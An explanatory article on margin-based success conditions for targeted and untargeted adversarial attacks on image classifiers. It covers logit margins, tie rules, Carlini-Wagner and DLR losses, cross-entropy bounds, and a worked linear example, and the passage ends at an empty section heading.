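# Margin-based misclassification constraints in targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks

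## Classifier scores, decision boundaries and the two attack goals

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes a trained classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier might sort photographs by what they show, or PDF files into harmless and malicious ones. The attacker changes only the input, not the trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies such attacks as "evasion" and calls the altered inputs adversarial examples, which stay close to the original by some measure of distance but change the model's prediction. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made Inception v3, an image classifier with 1,000 classes, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

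Most attack algorithms track their progress with a margin, a difference between class scores whose sign tells whether the attack has met its goal.

### From scores to a predicted class

A classifier with K classes computes K raw scores for an input x. These are the logits, and z_k is the logit of class k. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

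p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

People usually read p_k as the probability that the model assigns to class k. The predicted class, C(x), is the class with the highest score, whether the scores are logits or probabilities, because softmax preserves their order. For example, logits of 4, 3 and 1 for three classes give probabilities of about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, so class 1 has the highest score in both cases.

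The true label of an input is the class it belongs to, which the classifier may get wrong even before an attack. Authors differ on which label an untargeted attack should move the input away from. Carlini and Wagner use the true label, while Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the classifier's prediction for the original input. Here, the reference label y means either one. The two labels are the same when the classifier is right about the original input, but misclassified inputs raise the question of where an attack should start.

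Each possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one for each predicted class. A decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero, meaning that the two scores being compared are equal. In the example, the boundary for an attacker who wants to leave class 1 lies where z_1 equals the larger of z_2 and z_3. For an attacker who wants class 3 specifically, the boundary lies where z_3 equals the larger of z_1 and z_2, and an input can cross from class 1 into class 2 without coming near it.

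### Measuring the change

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x. Image attacks usually scale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, and x + δ has to stay inside that range to remain an image. Three norms are in common use for the size of δ:

- The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value.
- The L0 norm counts how many values changed at all.

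The choice of norm can change which of two perturbations counts as smaller. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, a common budget, produces a change with an L∞ norm of about 0.03 and an L2 norm of about 1.74. Switching a single value from 0 to 1 produces a change with both norms equal to 1, which is smaller than the first change in L2 but more than thirty times larger in L∞. Carlini and Wagner grant that no such norm captures human perception perfectly, and they decline to say which is best. They also note that stored pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker who has computed a continuous δ must round it, which can spoil part of the result when the perturbation is very small.

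### Two goals, two problems

Both attack goals are conditions on the predicted class. An untargeted attack succeeds when C(x + δ) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds when C(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y is a class the attacker chose beforehand. A successful targeted attack therefore also meets the untargeted goal, but an untargeted attack can succeed by producing a third class, which misses the target. Gambella, Ghaddar and Naoum-Sawaya (2019), in *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning*, mention an intermediate case in which the attack succeeds if the predicted class is any member of a chosen set.

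One can also build an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. Carlini and Wagner describe the direct untargeted attack as a version of this that needs less computation but is often less accurate. Attacking every class takes a lot of computation when there are 1,000 of them, so they sampled 100 targets per image instead. The size of the perturbation also depends heavily on the target. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of their attacks needed a mean L2 perturbation of 1.94 for the easiest wrong class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. A figure for "targeted attacks" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the targets were chosen.

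Each goal can then go into either of two optimisation problems. The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = t (or ≠ y), with x + δ in the allowed range

In the fixed-budget problem, the limit ε is set in advance, and the attacker looks for any change within it that achieves the attack's goal. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) write the untargeted version as maximising the classification error over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the error is 1 if C(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 otherwise.

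An exact solution to the minimum-norm problem would settle the fixed-budget problem at nearly every ε, because an adversarial example exists within any budget above the smallest distance and within none below it. Researchers cannot count on exact solutions for large networks, however, and practical algorithms for the two problems behave differently. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) describes a trade-off between causing misclassification and keeping perturbations small. Attacks that prioritize misclassification produce confident errors but large perturbations, while those that prioritize small perturbations produce inputs that are only just misclassified. Fixed-budget attacks search for the worst error within the budget, and minimum-norm attacks end close to the decision boundary. Researchers score fixed-budget attacks by their success rate at a given ε and minimum-norm attacks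 by their mean or median perturbation size. The median is the budget at which half of the attacks succeed.

### What the attacker can see

Chen and colleagues sort attackers by their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients. The gradient of a score with respect to the input gives the direction in which a small change raises that score fastest. A score-based attacker sees only the output probabilities, but can estimate gradients by querying many nearby inputs. A label-only attacker, whom Chen and colleagues call decision-based, sees only the predicted class.

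With white-box access, an attacker can compute the margin and its gradient. With only the full probabilities, the attacker can still compute the margin, because the logarithm of p_i/p_j equals z_i − z_j. In the example above, the logarithm of 0.705/0.260 is about 1, the gap between logits 4 and 3. With labels alone, the attacker learns only whether the goal holds, which reveals the sign of the margin but not its size.

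NIST divides attacks more coarsely into white-box, black-box, and a grey area between them for attackers who know, for example, the architecture but not the parameters. It notes that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and says they are studied mainly because they test a system against the worst case and help to evaluate defences. Attackers with little access can train a substitute model and attack that instead, since the resulting adversarial examples often work on the original model too.

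### Why the goal itself gives gradients nothing to follow

A gradient attack repeatedly computes the gradient of some quantity and moves the input a short way along it. This works only if the quantity responds to small changes in the input, and the attack goal does not.

The untargeted goal can be written as a step function that equals 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. For the earlier input with logits 4, 3 and 1 and reference label 1, suppose a small change to the input moves the logits to 3.7, 3.4 and 1. The attacker has closed most of the gap between the first two logits, but the function stays at 0 until the second overtakes the first, when it jumps to 1. Its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so at the starting point it doesn't show the attacker which direction to move in. The difference z_2 − z_1 rises from −1 to −0.3 over the same change,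 and its gradient points towards further progress.

The targeted condition has the same defect. Carlini and Wagner say that existing algorithms cannot handle the constraint C(x + δ) = t directly because it is "highly non-linear", so they replace it with an inequality on a function that optimisers can work with. Robey and colleagues reach the same conclusion for the untargeted, fixed-budget problem.

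Gambella and colleagues, who write from operations research, take an approach that avoids gradients. They express "differs from y" with a binary variable that forces the number of the predicted class to be either below or above y. Their simpler alternative is again a score inequality, which requires some other class to score higher than y. Both versions need more work before a solver can handle them. The first contains a nested optimisation, the search for the highest-scoring class, and needs special reformulations or approximations. The second adds one function for each wrong class, equal to that class's lead over y, or to zero if it has no lead. These functions must then be rewritten in mixed-integer form, in which some variables may take only whole values. Gambella and colleagues note that finding the true optimum remains hard, especially for neural networks.

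Training avoids the same step function by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the 0-or-1 error, so lowering it also limits the error. Attackers get no such guarantee from maximizing cross-entropy, because raising an upper bound on the error does not necessarily raise the error itself.

Robey and colleagues give an example, shown here with numbers filled in. Suppose there are 1,000 classes and class 1 is correct. One perturbation leaves the probabilities almost equal: 0.0011 for class 1, 0.0009 for class 2 and 0.001 for each of the rest. Class 1 still has the highest probability, so the attack fails, yet the cross-entropy is about 6.8. Another perturbation gives class 1 a probability of 0.4999 and class 2 a probability of 0.5001. This attack succeeds, but its cross-entropy is only 0.69.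 An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the perturbation that fails. Maximising the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the correct-class probability would select the successful one, because that difference is negative in the first case and positive in the second. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the general argument that maximising such a surrogate can miss an adversarial example even when the optimiser finds the true maximum. Because the outputs in this example are hand-made, they prove that cross-entropy can mislead an attacker but not how often it does so on trained networks.

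### Two early formulations

The margin idea predates the best-known work on neural networks. Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied detectors with two classes, legitimate and malicious, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013). Each detector computes a single number g(x), the discriminant function, and flags the input as malicious unless g(x) is negative. In this early fixed-budget attack, the attacker starts from a malicious sample and minimises g while staying within a distance d_max of that sample.

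Biggio and colleagues had the attacker push g as low as the budget allowed, because a defender could catch a sample that only just crossed the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly. Gradient descent could get stuck in a flat region with g still positive, far from any real data, so they added a term that pulls the sample towards known legitimate ones, though this requires more modifications. *AdversariaLib* (2016), a software library for such tests, illustrates the basic attack with a handwritten 3 that gradient descent alters until g is no longer positive and the classifier labels it a 7.

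Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the name "adversarial examples" and posed the targeted minimum-norm problem for deep networks, which is finding the perturbation r with the smallest L2 norm for which f(x + r) equals the target class l and all pixels stay between 0 and 1. They could not solve this directly, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the training loss for the target class, and searched over the weight. Gambella and colleagues note that this replacement is exact when the loss is convex. The loss of a deep network is generally not convex.

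*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, disputes the common belief that adversarial machine learning began in 2014, and stresses that much of the work on evasion developed independently of the discovery of adversarial examples in deep networks. Current attacks keep the structure of both formulations but use different losses and optimisers.

### Which sign means success

From here on, a positive margin means the attack has met its goal. For an untargeted attack, the margin is the highest logit among the other classes minus z_y; for a targeted attack, it is z_t minus the highest other logit. Many papers use the opposite sign, often because they minimise a loss, so readers comparing papers can easily get a result backwards.

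| Work | Quantity | Value at success | Compared with the margin here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | discriminant g | negative | opposite sign |
| Carlini and Wagner | objective f | zero or negative | opposite sign |
| Chen and colleagues | S, computed on probabilities | positive | same sign |
| Robey and colleagues | "negative margin" M | positive | same sign |
| Cinà and colleagues | loss L | low | opposite direction |

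Papers differ in their symbols as well as their sign conventions. Cinà and colleagues write z for the softmax values and f for the logits, whereas Carlini and Wagner use Z for the logits and f for the function they minimise.

### What counts as evidence

Some claims about margins follow from the definitions alone, so they can be proved for every classifier that picks the class with the highest score. Such proofs don't find adversarial examples. Researchers also try to prove that no adversarial examples exist within some distance of a given input. Carlini and Wagner describe this as a lower bound on robustness, which is sound but much harder to obtain. The exact condition in such a proof matters. Gambella and colleagues discuss an integer program that required more than misclassification, so adversarial examples could still exist when the program had no solution.

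When an attack algorithm finds an adversarial example, anyone can check it by running the classifier, and its distance from the original input is an upper bound on robustness. An attack's failure is only weak evidence that a classifier is robust. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built attacks that succeeded every time, showing that the 0.5% rate was due to the weakness of the older attacks. NIST similarly warns that people adopt many defences because they appear to work, not because anyone has proved that they do.

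Testing whether the loss is responsible for an attack's strength requires changing the loss while holding everything else fixed. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objective functions using the same optimiser on 1,000 instances, and repeated the comparison for three ways of keeping pixels in range. Such experiments can show whether the loss caused a difference in attack strength, at least for the models and settings tested.

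Benchmarks cover many more attacks but control fewer variables. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attack implementations under the same limit on queries to the model. Users can see from such a ranking which software finds small perturbations, but two entries may differ in loss, step size, restarts and starting point all at once. Sometimes they also differ in code quality, and Cinà and colleagues found five programming errors in the attacks they ran.

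## What the sign of the margin proves for each attack goal

The proofs about margins all rely on the rule that the classifier outputs the class with the highest score. For example, a four-class classifier is given a photograph of a cat and computes logits of 4 for cat, 2.5 for dog, 1 for fox and −1 for car. It correctly predicts cat, so the reference label y is cat under either definition. One attacker wants any prediction except cat, and another wants fox.

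Write U for the untargeted margin and T_t for the margin of an attack on target t:

U = (largest z_k with k ≠ y) − z_y

T_t = z_t − (largest z_k with k ≠ t)

For the original photograph, U is 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and T_fox is 1 − 4 = −3. The table adds two perturbed versions of the same photograph.

| Input | Cat | Dog | Fox | Car | U | T_fox | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −1 | −1.5 | −3 | cat |
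| Version A | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.2 | −1.5 | dog |
| Version B | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.4 | dog |

In version A, the untargeted attack has succeeded but the attack targeting fox has not. The targeted attack has halved the deficit, but fox's logit must now exceed dog's instead of cat's, because T_fox compares fox with whichever other class currently has the highest logit.

### The proof, and the case of a tie

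If U is positive, some class other than y has a higher logit than y, so the classifier outputs another class. If U is negative, y has the highest logit, so the classifier outputs y. If T_t is positive, t has the highest logit, so the classifier outputs t. If T_t is negative, at least one class has a higher logit than t, so the classifier outputs something else. This holds regardless of the network's architecture, its training or the size of the perturbation.

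When U is zero, y shares the highest logit with at least one other class, and the output depends on how the software breaks ties. Commonly, it returns the tied class that comes first in the list. If cat and dog tie at 3.0 and cat comes first, the classifier outputs cat. An attacker who wants any output except cat has failed, while one who wants any output except dog has succeeded, even though both have a margin of zero. If ties count as failures, the margin is positive exactly when the attack succeeds.

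Papers differ on whether a tie counts as success. Carlini and Wagner look for a function f that is zero or negative if and only if the classifier outputs t. Their logit version is −T_t with negative values set to zero. It equals zero at a tie, so they count a tie as success. Chen and colleagues require a strictly positive margin, so they count a tie as failure. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020), in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks*, also exclude ties by requiring z_y minus the largest other logit to be below zero. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, count an untargeted attack as successful when a wrong class matches or exceeds the true class.

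One of the seven functions that Carlini and Wagner tried, 0.5 − p_t (again with negative values replaced by zero), does not meet their own definition, for a reason unrelated to ties. With more than two classes, a probability of one half is sufficient for the target to win but not necessary. In version A, dog has the highest probability, about 0.485, so an attack targeting dog has succeeded, yet the function equals 0.015.

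The choice between "at least zero" and "above zero" matters most for the minimum-norm problem. Logits normally change continuously with the input, so an input with a strictly positive margin can be moved slightly back towards the original and still have a positive margin. If the margin must be above zero, there is therefore no smallest successful perturbation in L2 or L∞, only a limit that successful perturbations approach. If a tie counts as success, the smallest perturbation does exist, but it generally lies on the decision boundary, where the classifier may still output the old label.

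*An Efficient and Margin-Approaching Zero-Confidence Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2019) avoids both problems by requiring, in effect, U ≥ e for a small positive number e. This forces the result past the boundary, and a smallest perturbation still exists. The paper uses "margin" to mean the distance from an input to the decision boundary in input space, rather than a difference between scores.

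Chen and colleagues compute both margins on probabilities, which gives them the same signs as the logit margins but different sizes. In the example, the untargeted margin of −1.5 becomes about −0.61, and version A's margin of 0.2 becomes about 0.09. Rounding can also create ties between probabilities whose logits differ. In networks trained with defensive distillation, Carlini and Wagner found that the probabilities of wrong classes are usually so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The wrong class closest to overtaking y can then be identified from the logits but not from the probabilities.

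### What the sign implies for cross-entropy

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, defines probabilistic robustness as the probability that the margin U is negative when an input is perturbed at random from a chosen distribution. Ties rarely matter here. If the tied inputs form a surface with no volume, a perturbation drawn from a continuous distribution lands on it with probability zero.

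The main theorem bounds this probability from below using cross-entropy, so it needs a link between the margin and the cross-entropy. It assumes that the lowest scaled cross-entropy of any successful input is above zero. The margin is enough to prove this assumption. If U is at least zero, some wrong class has a probability at least as high as p_y. These two probabilities sum to at most 1, so p_y is at most 1/2 and the cross-entropy is at least log 2, or about 0.693.

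The share of random perturbations that succeed cannot exceed the share with a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, which cannot exceed the mean cross-entropy divided by 0.693. If the mean cross-entropy is 0.07, at least 89% of the perturbations fail. This bound covers only random perturbations, so an attacker who searches for one that succeeds may still find it.

If y has the highest of K probabilities, p_y is at least 1/K, so the cross-entropy is at most log K. A cross-entropy above log K therefore proves that the untargeted attack has succeeded, while one below log 2 proves that it has failed. Between these values, cross-entropy alone cannot determine whether the attack succeeded. With four classes, this range runs from 0.693 to 1.386 and includes version A's cross-entropy of 0.92. If the probability that version A gives to dog, fox and car were spread evenly, each would have about 0.20. Cat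 would then lead with 0.40, and the cross-entropy would be the same.

The range of cross-entropy values that don't determine whether an input is misclassified widens as classes are added. With 1,000 classes, it runs from 0.693 to 6.91. Robey and colleagues used two hand-made outputs to argue against cross-entropy. Both fall just inside the range, the successful attack near the low end and the failed one near the high end.

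### Untargeted success is the union of the targeted successes

Zhang and colleagues write both goals as a single condition, that C(x + δ) belongs to a set of acceptable labels. The set contains only t for a targeted attack and every label except y for an untargeted attack. The untargeted set is the union of the targeted sets for all t ≠ y, so an untargeted attack succeeds on an input exactly when at least one of these targeted attacks does.

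The same result follows from the margins, except when wrong classes tie for the highest logit. If T_t is positive for some t ≠ y, then z_t is above z_y, so U is positive. Conversely, suppose U is positive and let t be a class with the highest logit. Since t is not y, T_t is positive unless a second wrong class has the same logit. If dog and fox tie at 3 while cat has 2, the classifier will not output cat, and U is 1, but T_dog and T_fox are both zero. If ties count as success, this exception disappears, and U is at least zero exactly when some T_t with t ≠ y is at least zero.

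Let d be the smallest distance at which an untargeted attack can succeed, and d_t the smallest for target t. (Under the strict rule, "smallest" means the limit that successful distances approach.) Every perturbation that reaches t also leaves y, so d is no larger than any d_t. Any perturbation that leaves y must reach some wrong class, so d is also no smaller than the smallest d_t, and the two are equal. A proof that no untargeted adversarial example exists within a budget therefore covers every target, while a proof for one target doesn't rule out adversarial examples in the other wrong classes.

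This result applies to the true smallest distances, while published figures give the distances that algorithms reached. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed a mean perturbation of 0.32 in the untargeted case and 0.96 for an average target, which is consistent with the proof. But an untargeted run on a single image can return a larger perturbation than a targeted run on the same image. When this happens, the untargeted run has missed a closer adversarial example that the targeted run found.

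The sizes of the margins are also related. While U is negative, it equals the largest targeted margin among the wrong classes. In the original photograph, those margins are −1.5 for dog, −3 for fox and −5 for car, so U is −1.5. An attacker who raises U from there is therefore working on whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit. Once U is positive, the equality can fail. In version B, U is 1.0 because dog leads cat by 1.0, but T_dog is 0.4 because dog leads fox by 0.4.

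### Overtaking the reference label is not enough for a targeted attack

Some attacks replace the margin with the difference z_t − z_y, which compares only two classes. If this difference is positive, y does not have the highest logit, so the classifier does not predict y. It may not predict t either, because a third class can have a higher logit. In version B, fox (t) has a logit of 2.6 and cat (y) has 2.0, so the difference is 0.6, but the classifier outputs dog.

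This is not a problem for the untargeted goal. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, point out that the classifier keeps the right answer if and only if z_t − z_y is negative for every wrong class t, so one positive difference proves misclassification. Their MultiTargeted attack, which is untargeted despite its name, raises a different one of these differences at each restart.

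A targeted attack has succeeded when z_t − z_k is positive for all K − 1 classes k other than t. T_t is the smallest of these differences. In version B, the differences for fox are 0.6 against cat, −0.4 against dog and 3.6 against car, so T_fox is −0.4.

### What the confidence offset adds

A perturbation that barely crosses the boundary meets the goal, but an attacker may want more than that. Carlini and Wagner therefore minimise

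f = max(−T_t, −κ)

where κ, the confidence offset, is zero or positive. The function falls as T_t rises and stops falling when T_t reaches κ. With κ = 0, which they used for their main attacks, it becomes flat as soon as t ties for first place. With κ = 1 and dog as the target, version A has not reached the flat part: T_dog is 0.2, so the function still rewards another 0.8. The classifier already outputs dog, however. When κ is above zero, a value of f above −κ does not mean that the attack has failed.

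T_t ≥ κ requires p_t to be at least e^κ times the probability of every other class, or about 7.4 times for κ = 2. For a given κ, the guaranteed minimum p_t falls as the number of classes grows, because many other classes can each hold a small share of the probability. For κ = 2, the minimum is about 0.71 with four classes and less than 0.01 with 1,000.

An untargeted attack can use the same offset by requiring U ≥ κ. The result is confidence that the answer is not y, but not necessarily confidence in any particular wrong answer. Version B meets an untargeted offset of 1, but none of its targeted margins exceeds 0.4.

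Carlini and Wagner wanted the extra confidence so that adversarial examples made on one model would transfer, meaning they would also fool another model. They trained two MNIST models, each on half of the training data, and varied κ from 0 to 40. The share of examples that also fooled the second model rose roughly linearly until κ reached about 20, then levelled off near 100%. When the second model was defensively distilled, this share reached 100% only at κ = 40.

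These values are hard to carry over to other networks because κ is measured in logits, whose scale varies between networks. In the same work, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. An offset of 1 is therefore substantial for the ordinary network but almost negligible for the distilled one.

### Removing the scale of the logits

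Adding the same number to all logits, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change any prediction. The margin is a difference between logits, so adding a constant leaves it unchanged, but multiplying the logits scales it by the same factor. If the example classifier's logits were all 100 times larger, it would still predict cat for the photograph, but U would be −150.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a loss that ignores both changes, as the prediction does. They warn that extreme rescaling could in principle cause gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop giving the attacker a useful direction even though adversarial examples exist. Their solution is to divide the margin by another difference between logits. With the logits sorted from highest to lowest as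 s_1, s_2, s_3 and so on, the Difference of Logits Ratio is

DLR = U / (s_1 − s_3)

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change DLR, because the number cancels from the numerator and denominator. For the original photograph, DLR is −1.5 / (4 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 when every logit is 100 times larger. DLR is undefined when the three highest logits are equal, because the denominator is then zero. Otherwise the denominator is positive, so DLR has the same sign as U and proves the same thing about the prediction. When y has the highest logit, DLR equals −(s_1 − s_2)/(s_1 − s_3), which lies between −1 and 0 because s_2 is at least as large as s_3.

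DLR needs at least three classes because of its denominator. With only two, the natural substitute would be s_1 − s_2, which is the absolute value of U. The ratio would then be −1 before the input crosses the decision boundary and 1 after, so the loss would again be a step function with no gradient for an attacker to follow. Attacks on the harmful-or-harmless detectors in early work on evasion therefore cannot use DLR.

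Dividing by s_1 − s_3 also changes how the attack measures progress. Croce and Hein note that the denominator favours inputs on which y and the runner-up are close together and both well above the third class. But DLR can rise even when the runner-up has not gained on y. If fox falls from 1 to −0.5 in the original photograph while the other logits stay the same, DLR rises from −0.5 to −0.33 and U stays at −1.5. Experiments are needed to determine whether DLR or the plain margin makes the stronger attack.

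### Why targeted DLR does not certify the target

Croce and Hein's targeted version is

targeted DLR = (z_t − z_y) / (s_1 − (s_3 + s_4)/2)

The denominator was changed so that the loss would not stay constant while the target class has the third-highest logit. In the fox attack, cat has the highest logit, 4, and fox the third highest, 1, so the old denominator gives (1 − 4)/(4 − 1) = −1. The loss would stay at −1 however much fox's logit rose, as long as fox remained third. The new denominator is 4 − (1 − 1)/2 = 4, which gives a loss of −0.75, and raising fox's logit to 1.2 brings the loss to about −0.72. The drawback is that the new formula needs at least four classes.

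The numerator is the difference z_t − z_y, so this loss has the same weakness as that difference. Croce and Hein describe the loss as a way to induce misclassification into class t, but a positive value proves only that the classifier does not predict y. Rony and colleagues remark that the loss's value does not guarantee which class the model predicts. A negative value does, however, rule out t.

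Rony and colleagues needed a constraint whose sign they could rely on. Their attack is built on an augmented Lagrangian method, which turns a constraint into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's weight as it goes, and they wanted a negative value to mean success for both goals. For the untargeted form they only had to reverse the sign. For the targeted form they also replaced the numerator:

DLR⁺ = −U / (s_1 − s_3)

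tDLR⁺ = −T_t / (s_1 − (s_3 + s_4)/2)

The second formula now compares t with the highest-scoring of all other classes. When the denominators are positive, DLR⁺ is negative exactly when U is positive, and tDLR⁺ is negative exactly when T_t is positive. A tie gives zero, which fails the strict constraint.

| Input | DLR | DLR⁺ | Targeted DLR, fox | tDLR⁺, fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
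| Version A | 0.13 | −0.13 | −0.47 | 0.55 |
| Version B | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The last row shows why the numerator had to change. For version B, targeted DLR is positive even though the classifier outputs dog. The modified form is also positive, but in that form a positive value means that the fox attack has not succeeded.

### Where the proofs stop

If a budget ε permits an adversarial example, the maximum of U within that budget is positive, as Croce and Hein observe. The converse also holds, so maximising U exactly would show whether an adversarial example exists. But gradient methods climb from a starting point, and the sign of U doesn't guarantee that they reach the maximum.

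Gowal and colleagues show this with a classifier that has one input and three classes. The numbers here are illustrative. Class 0 is correct, and the attacker may choose any δ from −1 to 1. Suppose z_1 − z_0 = −0.5 + 0.4δ and z_2 − z_0 = −0.5 − 0.8δ, and let U be the larger of the two. At δ = −1, U is 0.3, so an adversarial example exists. From any starting point above zero, however, U rises to the right, so the attacker climbs to δ = 1, where U is −0.1 and the classifier is still correct. A random start fails half the time, so two independent starts succeed with probability 75%. MultiTargeted raises each difference separately, which takes two runs and always succeeds here.

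In a test on a million random linear classifiers of this kind, gradient ascent on U with two starts found a misclassified input in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. The rate was 100% when both wrong classes were within reach and 92.39% when only one was.

Gowal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, MultiTargeted finds the best attack if it runs at least once for each wrong class and the allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In a linear model, each difference z_t − z_y is a linear function, so an attacker who climbs it over a convex set cannot get stuck at a lower peak. U is the largest of these differences and can have a separate peak for each. The proof does not extend to deep networks in general, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary gradient ascent on U does better than MultiTargeted.

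Zhang and colleagues prove convergence for their 2019 attack without requiring the model to be linear, but one of the theorem's assumptions is that the attack has already entered the neighbourhood of a local optimum.

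## Why the original input must start on the correct side

An untargeted attack succeeds when the margin U is positive. If the true label is the reference label and the classifier gets the original input wrong, U is already positive, so the smallest successful perturbation is zero.

The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest δ that makes U(x + δ) positive. If U(x) is already positive, δ = 0 meets that condition. Its norm is 0 and every other perturbation has a positive norm, so δ = 0 is the only solution. This holds for every classifier and for all three norms, and replacing U with T_t gives the same result for a targeted attack. The fixed-budget problem becomes trivial too, because the attack succeeds at every ε, including ε = 0.

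A minimum perturbation of zero is the correct solution to the problem as posed, but it indicates only that the classifier was already wrong about x, which running the classifier once would have shown. It doesn't measure how easily an attacker can cause a mistake.

### Every path to a successful input crosses the boundary

Suppose that U(x) is negative and that some other allowed input x′ has a positive margin. The line segment from x to x′ consists of the points x + s(x′ − x) for s from 0 to 1. If the margin changes continuously with the input, it must equal zero somewhere along the segment, so the segment meets the decision boundary at some s strictly between 0 and 1. In L2 or L∞, that meeting point is s times as far from x as x′ is. Every successful input is therefore farther from x than some point on the boundary.

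Continuity also means that the margin stays negative in some small region around x, so the distance to the boundary is above zero. A nearest boundary point exists as long as the allowed range is closed and bounded, as the range of pixel values is. The minimum-norm problem then has a positive number to look for, and no successful perturbation can be smaller than the distance to the boundary. (The margin could touch zero and turn negative again. In that case, the nearest boundary point may be closer than any input with a positive margin.)

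The path does not have to be straight. An iterative attack that takes large steps may never land on the boundary, but the segment between its last unsuccessful point and its first successful one crosses the boundary, and repeatedly halving that segment can locate the crossing.

Some classifiers have no continuous margin. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (Cheng, Le et al., 2018) attacks gradient boosting decision trees, whose output jumps from one value to another as the input changes. For these, it uses a distance that depends only on labels, g(θ), which is the smallest distance along a search direction θ at which the classifier no longer outputs the reference label. The label must still change somewhere on a path from a failing input to a successful one, even if the margin is never exactly zero at the change. But without continuity, the original input x may lie right beside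 a jump, so a correct label at x no longer guarantees that the distance is above zero.

### A linear example

Take a classifier with two input values, a and b, and two classes, and let the untargeted margin be

U = 3a + 4b − 10

The classifier outputs the reference label when 3a + 4b < 10. The margin U changes fastest along the direction (3, 4), by √(3² + 4²) = 5 per unit of L2 distance, so the distance from any point to the boundary is |U|/5.

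At (0, 0) the margin is −10, and the nearest boundary point is (1.2, 1.6), at distance 2. The attacker has to move the input slightly more than 2 to cross the boundary.

At (2, 2) the margin is 6 + 8 − 10 = +4. The classifier is already wrong, so the true minimum perturbation is 0. The distance to the boundary, 0.8, is how far the input must move before the classifier gets it right.

A method that projects the input onto the boundary without checking the sign of U will confuse the two. For this margin, the projection adds

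δ = −(U/25) × (3, 4)

From (0, 0), the formula correctly gives (1.2, 1.6). From (2, 2), it gives (−0.48, −0.64), which moves the input by 0.8 to (1.52, 1.36), at the edge of the correct class. Attackers often overshoot slightly to make sure they cross the boundary. An overshoot of 2% would move the input by 0.816 and bring the margin to −0.08, so the classifier would now correctly label an input it had originally misclassified.

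The error is in the constraint. The projection solves U(x + δ) = 0, but the attack only requires a positive margin. If a tie counts as success and the projection is onto the whole region where U ≥ 0, the point (2, 2) stays where it is.

These two points can give three different mean distances. The mean is 1 using the true minimum for each point, 1.4 if a method projects both onto the boundary without checking whether they are already misclassified, and 2 if the evaluator leaves out the misclassified point.

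An attacker who searches over directions also has no basis for choosing one at (2, 2), because arbitrarily small steps succeed in every direction and the distance g is zero for all of them. From (0, 0), g is about 3.33 along the a axis, 2.5 along the b axis and 2 along (3, 4), so some directions are better than others.

### What the clipped loss does from the wrong side

Attacks that minimise a clipped margin loss don't project onto the boundary, and their behaviour at (2, 2) depends on the confidence offset κ. Suppose the attacker minimises

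‖δ‖² + c × max(−U(x + δ), −κ)

where the norm is L2 and c is a penalty weight that sets how much the loss counts against the size of the change.

With κ = 0, the loss at (2, 2) is max(−4, 0) = 0. It is also 0 at all nearby points, so its gradient is zero and only the term ‖δ‖² remains. That term is smallest at δ = 0, so the attack leaves the input unchanged and returns the true minimum.

With κ = 6, the loss starts at max(−4, −6) = −4 and falls until the margin reaches 6. Moving the input a distance s along (3, 4) raises the margin to 4 + 5s, which equals 6 at s = 0.4. When the weight c is below 0.16, the objective is lowest at s = 2.5c, so a weight of 0.08 moves the input by 0.2 and raises the margin to 5. At any weight of 0.16 or more, the input moves the full 0.4, to (2.24, 2.32), deeper into the wrong class.

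The record of such a run would contain a wrong label and a perturbation of size 0.4, just like the record of a genuine attack. But the input was misclassified from the start, and the perturbation only increased the model's confidence in the wrong label. From (0, 0), an attack must move the input 3.2 to meet the same offset, including 2 to reach the boundary.

### True label or predicted label

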